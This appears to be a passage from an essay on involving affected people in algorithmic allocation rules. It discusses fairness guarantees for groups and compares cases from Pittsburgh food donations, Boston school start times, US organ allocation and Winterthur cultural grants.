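Jury learning, a method summarised in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, makes the choice of whose judgments count more visible. It predicts how individual raters would judge something, then combines the predictions for a jury whose make-up the developer specifies. A council could debate whether tenants should hold half the seats. But the predictions would still be based on the tenants who supplied ratings, and AI stand-ins for absent voters have the same weakness.

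Guarantees for groups take a different approach by limiting how badly a system can treat a minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that a group's preferred option should have a probability of being chosen, π, that is at least a fixed fraction α of the group's population share, w:

π / w ≥ α.

With α = 1, a group gets its choice at least as often as under the lottery described earlier, which adopts the preferences of one randomly chosen participant. The strictest form of a companion condition also prevents a group from gaining more than its true share by misreporting its preferences.

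Huang and colleagues' multiplied score protects groups more strongly, but it suits rules for a chatbot better than it suits budgets. A chatbot's rules apply to everyone, so it makes sense to require agreement across groups. A budget can pay for several things, and requiring homeowners to approve whatever tenants need would leave tenants with very little.

All these guarantees depend on how the developer measures group size. If w comes from the ratings, tenants count as a quarter of the town and their guarantee covers a quarter of the decisions. If w comes from the census, their guarantee covers half of the decisions, but the preferences attributed to all tenants are still those of the few who took part.

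A town can check for this directly by drawing a small random sample of people who didn't vote and trying hard to reach them, with home visits and payment for their time. If 100 absent tenants answered, the town could estimate their support for the car park to within about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 40 per cent from the 20 per cent found among tenants who voted, a difference that would show weighting to be misleading. The hardest people to reach might still refuse, but the town would at least have asked them before training a system without their answers.

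## Cases of allocation systems built with or without the people affected

Before introducing a system to divide food donations, 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, consulted many of the people affected, but not the people who eat the food. The American organ transplant network, a Swiss arts foundation and school officials in Boston have also had to decide whom to ask about a rule. The transplant network and the Boston officials then had to decide what to do when people objected.

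### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Shops and canteens with surplus food call the charity. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive the food, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. Each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day, and dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient. As a result, a fifth of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so someone had to decide how much extra driving was acceptable.

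In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), 23 participants each built a model of their own judgement about which organisation should receive a food donation. The participants were three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

1. From earlier interviews, the researchers chose eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area served and the time since an organisation's last donation.
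2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of organisations and said which should get a donation. A program then found the weights β that best explained these choices, scoring an organisation with factors x as β · x.
3. Participants who wanted to could also write a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each factor.
4. They answered 50 new comparisons and saw where the two models disagreed with each other or with their answers. Without knowing which model was which, they picked the one that represented them better.
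5. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a Borda count combines the rankings, favouring organisations that beat the others most often on average.

Fifteen people completed every step, and ten of them chose the learned model. On average, the learned models matched 83 per cent of their owners' answers to the new comparisons, and the handwritten rules matched 78 per cent. A shelter director kept his own rule, which matched 76 per cent of his answers, although the learned model matched 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case choices.

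These models are AI stand-ins for the participants, but the objection about consent is weaker here than for the ballots predicted in Aarau, because most participants inspected their model and chose it. However, they approved it only once, not for each donation. Eight participants left before making that choice, and the final system still used their learned models.

The participants also discussed how much say each group should have. All but one thought it should depend on people's roles, and on average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. The three staff members therefore had about 15 votes each out of 100, compared with three for each recipient organisation. Staff received the largest share mostly because the other participants thought they understood the whole operation best.

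The system recommends twelve organisations for each donation and shows how each group ranked them, and a dispatcher makes the final choice. Almost all participants liked this arrangement. One staff member said a computer would never know that people at a particular place love peaches and bake pies with them.

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 donations from 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Participants' models |
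|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Participation explains only part of the more equal distribution. On the Gini index, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, the dispatchers scored 68 and the models 42. Picking organisations at random was more equal still, at 32. The models were distinctive in sending more food to poorer areas without lengthening the drives. The gains might be smaller in practice. The test excluded organisations that were closed or didn't handle that type of food, but real dispatchers may also meet refusals, which could be one reason they return to the same few places.

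In interviews conducted by the people who had built the system, every participant said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer and more trustworthy. There was no comparison group. One volunteer's mixed answer is more informative. She considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food. Staff members learned that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour larger organisations, and that some volunteers minded long drives less than the staff had assumed.

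Pantry clients, the group with the most at stake, had no model of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches the pantry and that the charity didn't have their contact details. Staff at the recipient organisations therefore spoke for them, based on what the staff thought clients needed. All but one of the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to recruiting volunteers.

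### Boston's school start times

Boston Public Schools held a national competition in 2016 for a better way to plan bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. According to *From School Buses to Start Times*, the team's algorithm took 50 buses off the road in autumn 2017 and saved almost $5 million, without making the average student walk or ride longer. The team also used the algorithm to plan school start times, which affect how many buses a city needs because one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times.

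The district wanted teenagers to start school later because research had linked early starts to poorer learning. Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018* reports that the superintendent hoped up to 80 per cent of high schools could start after 8:00 and said this was "what the community has asked for". The MIT researchers had also found the existing times inequitable. In December 2017, the School Committee unanimously approved the first reform of start times in 30 years.

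The new timetable would have changed the hours of 85 per cent of schools, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019), and some elementary schools would have started as early as 7:15. The local blogger adamg (2017) wrote in *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* that more than 5,300 people had signed an online petition against it by 11 December. Hundreds of parents packed the meeting that week, and one told the committee, "Your algorithm does not value our kids." A statement on the website of the parents' group QUEST called the decision "not racially equitable" and said it would probably harm families of colour. The district never put the timetable into effect.

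The designers and the critics agree on more than the protest suggests. Bertsimas and colleagues, who designed the system, say in *Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019) that their method lets districts explore trade-offs and choose the times that best meet community needs. MIT's Sloan School of Management quotes Bertsimas calling early starts for teenagers a major public health crisis. Many protesters could have accepted all this and still refused to send a six-year-old to school at 7:15. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to policymakers and developers who tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked families' other values and constraints.

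Asking people about their aims could not have revealed this conflict, because later start times for high schools sound attractive until people see a timetable and learn who has to start earlier. One of the MIT researchers said the algorithm could narrow an astronomical number of timetables to a few hundred thousand for closer study. The district could have shown parents three or four of these, with the drawbacks of each, before the committee voted.

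But leaving parents out does not fully explain the protests, because the district used the same team's bus-routing algorithm for two years running, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, an account of the project. The new routes saved money without making the average student worse off, whereas the timetable would have placed a large and obvious burden on particular families. Those families might have protested just as strongly against a timetable that a committee of parents had drawn up.

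### Donor lungs

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. Since March 2023, each lung transplant candidate has received a score for every available organ, which should be offered first to the candidate with the highest score. The score comes from a published formula that does not require AI. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the maximum points for each part of the score before and after a disputed change.

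| Part of the score | From 2023 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Expected one-year survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected five-year survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match harder | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10 | 15 |

OPTN's lung committee, which includes transplant professionals and elected transplant recipients, assigned points in the allocation score to offset biological disadvantages. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (Krynychka and Hartwig, 2026) reports that early studies found more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths after 2023. Hartwig chaired the committee. Before-and-after comparisons also can't easily separate the score's effect from other changes over the same years.

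Organ procurement organisations didn't always follow the ranking. When a list is long and an organ is deteriorating, they may skip ahead to a hospital likely to accept it quickly. They placed about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence in 2024. In October 2025, HRSA reported that the practice had become more common since the new score was introduced, and OPTN's board told the lung committee to propose changes within weeks.

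The proposed remedy was to give more weight to short distances. Suppose Ana earns 60 of the 90 points that don't depend on distance, plus a fifth of the distance points. Ben, who is less ill but lives nearer, earns 55 points plus three fifths of the distance points. Under the 2023 weights, Ana leads by 62 to 61. Raising the distance weight to 15 multiplies all the other points by 85/90, so Ben leads by 60.9 to 59.7. (The change also altered how the score converts miles into points, which this example ignores.)

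The committee met on 17 November to consider simulations of three versions. One version, with a weight of 15 per cent, shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error. OPTN's summary of the meeting (2025) records several objections:

- Out-of-sequence placements were already falling without any change to the score.
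- Short candidates, who are more often women, already had less access to transplants and might lose more.
- Distance might not be the main cause of the delays. Hospitals have an hour to answer a first offer and then half an hour for each patient, so working through 20 patients can take 11 hours however close the hospitals are.

A patient representative asked for a monitoring period before any permanent change. HRSA's representatives replied that the network had designed the score to be adjusted, and that skipping patients broke the network's own policy and exposed it to lawsuits. Skipping patients also weakens the system's legitimacy. If procurement organisations bypass the ranking for about one lung in seven, patients aren't getting the procedure that OPTN promised them, however carefully the committee chose the weights.

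All 12 members who voted preferred to leave the score alone and keep monitoring. When asked for a fallback in case the board insisted on acting, nine chose the version with a 15 per cent weight and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that weight by 30 votes to 2, as an emergency measure. The board acknowledged the committee's unanimous discomfort in its summary (2025). Its resolution postponed public comment until after the change and set the measure to expire after 12 months unless the board made it permanent.

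### Objections after the decision

Patients' groups objected to the procedure as much as to the new weights. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained in a letter that the decision had gone ahead without clear public communication or patient engagement. When OPTN finally invited comments, with a deadline of 3 July 2026, one member of the public wrote that he wasn't qualified to judge the score's medical merits, but added, "What I can evaluate is confidence in the decision-making process." Such confidence is close to what researchers mean by procedural legitimacy.

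Other commenters supported reform. One, writing on behalf of a rural transplant programme, said its average distance to a donor hospital had grown from 185 to 681 miles under the 2023 score. The programme did only 11 transplants in each period it compared, but its patients also have a claim to a fair system, and waiting, as the committee preferred, would not have changed their situation.

The number of comments on each side is a poor measure of opinion. The Lung Transplant Foundation aimed for more than 500 submissions and offered a letter template that took one minute to use. Two comments posted on 1 July make the same four criticisms in nearly the same order. Patients who were too ill to write, or who didn't belong to an advocacy group, are probably missing from the comments, as tenants were from the imagined car park vote.

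A review board can also approve an exception that raises an individual patient's score, which comes close to the appeals that Daniels and Sabin require. But the reform reduced the points for existing exceptions proportionally, as OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* explains. A patient could therefore win an appeal and later lose part of its value when the general rule changes.

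### Kidneys

Kidney allocation was due to get a similar score, and *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) describes the design work. The team, which included Bertsimas from the Boston project, cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, which let them compare thousands of policies. They also built a website where members of the kidney committee could explore the results and search for better weights themselves. Parents in Boston had no comparable tool. However, the website was for committee members, and most patients would have seen only the committee's proposals.

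The kidney committee was still adding efficiency goals when it asked for public comment in early 2025. In feedback published in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), commenters called the approach promising and more equitable, though one thought it closely resembled a model the transplant community had rejected years before. By November 2025, OPTN had paused work on scores for organs other than lungs. In February 2026, its committees were meeting only for urgent matters, according to OPTN's summary of that month's board meeting (2026).

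Procurement organisations placed 4,595 kidneys out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020, as Yu (2026) reports in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* This growth weakens the case for blaming the lung score, because kidneys had no such score. A representative of the national transplant registry told the lung committee that out-of-sequence placement was associated with wider geographic sharing of all organs.

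In 2026, OPTN has therefore concentrated on how organisations use the kidney list rather than how the list ranks patients. A trial of faster placement for hard-to-use kidneys runs until 31 December. According to its agenda (2026), the board discussed new rules on out-of-sequence offers in August and planned to open them for public comment in September, this time before they took effect. HRSA has also opened a public dashboard that flags when patients are skipped contrary to policy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reforms organ procurement*. Such a record may be more useful to a patient who suspects unfair treatment than another explanation of the formula.

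### Cultural grants in Winterthur

The committee of Winterthur residents that awarded cultural grants in 2025 also set the parameters of the algorithm it used. Each member spread 15 points over the committee's eight aims. "Curiosity and learning" received 19 per cent of the weight and "tradition and history" 6 per cent. Members also said what share of the money should be allocated through these aims rather than through individual votes. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, with a median of 50, so the organisers split the money equally.

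This design corrected problems from the year before. In 2024, the committee had distributed half the money by equal shares and the other half through discussion. Yang and Scheurer report that the committee never discussed the most popular projects, because the vote had already funded them. Some members also didn't know whether to support what they personally liked or what would be good for the city. The 2025 version had members do both and combined the results in one count.

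The two halves were less independent than the equal split suggests, because members saw the groups' scores before casting their individual votes. Members were much more likely to give points to a project that had broad support from other groups, though some dropped projects the groups had already backed strongly. About a third of those surveyed said the algorithm had affected their choices. One felt that individual voices had been "somewhat lost". Another, who serves on the local board of a conservative party, said he had clearly been in the minority but was quite satisfied.

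His satisfaction is encouraging, but he was giving away a foundation's money and had little to lose. The applicants had the most to lose, and they didn't help design the rule. They could read the committee's aims in the call for projects, and the committee could cut their requests by up to 20 per cent. Yang and Scheurer suggest publishing why projects were skipped as well as receipts for the winners, but they present this as an ideal that would have to allow for voters' privacy.

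### Comparing the cases

| | Pittsburgh food | Boston schools | US lungs | Winterthur grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who shaped the rule | 23 people from four groups | School officials and MIT researchers | A specialist committee, then the board | 38 residents chosen by lot |
| How views were combined | Weighted Borda count | Officials chose among aims, and software searched for timetables | Votes on a formula's weights | Equal shares, with weights set by members |
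| What people could see | Each group's ranking | The new start times | The formula and its weights | Receipts for each winning project |
| How a result could change | A dispatcher picks another organisation | Public protest | Individual exceptions, and comments on the weights | Organisers revise the method each year |
| What happened | Better results in a test on past donations | The city dropped the timetable | The change took effect despite the committee's opposition | The committee funded 43 projects |

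The published cases in this table are not a random sample, so they could show a link between participation and success even if participation made no difference. The people who built the Pittsburgh and Winterthur systems also wrote the accounts of them, and the Boston timetable became well known because hundreds of parents protested. Studies and newspaper articles rarely cover an algorithm that a city introduces without consultation and residents quietly accept.

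The happiest participants also had the least at stake. Volunteers in Pittsburgh risked a longer drive, and committee members in Winterthur risked seeing a favourite project lose. Parents in Boston faced having to rearrange their working lives, and a lung patient who drops down the list may die. The two successful groups were also small, met researchers or organisers in person and were paid. Any of these differences could have made people more content with the result.

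The lung case had the most established arrangements for participation, including seats for transplant recipients, published simulations and a public comment process. It still doesn't fit a simple contrast between systems built with and without the people affected, because the dispute arose from the board's power to set all of these arrangements aside in an emergency. Whoever can change the weights later has at least as much influence as the people who first set them, so a town that consults residents about an allocation rule should also tell them who may revise it and on what grounds.

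Mistakes were also easier to correct in some cases than in others. A dispatcher can reject a bad recommendation before the food leaves the shop, and Winterthur's organisers could try a new method the next spring. In Boston, moving one school in the timetable could disturb the buses for several others, so the district couldn't easily satisfy the parents who objected one group at a time. A representative of the transplant registry warned that deaths on the lung waiting list are rare enough that a harmful change might not show up in the statistics for some time. Patients who lose their place before the emergency measure expires can't get it back.
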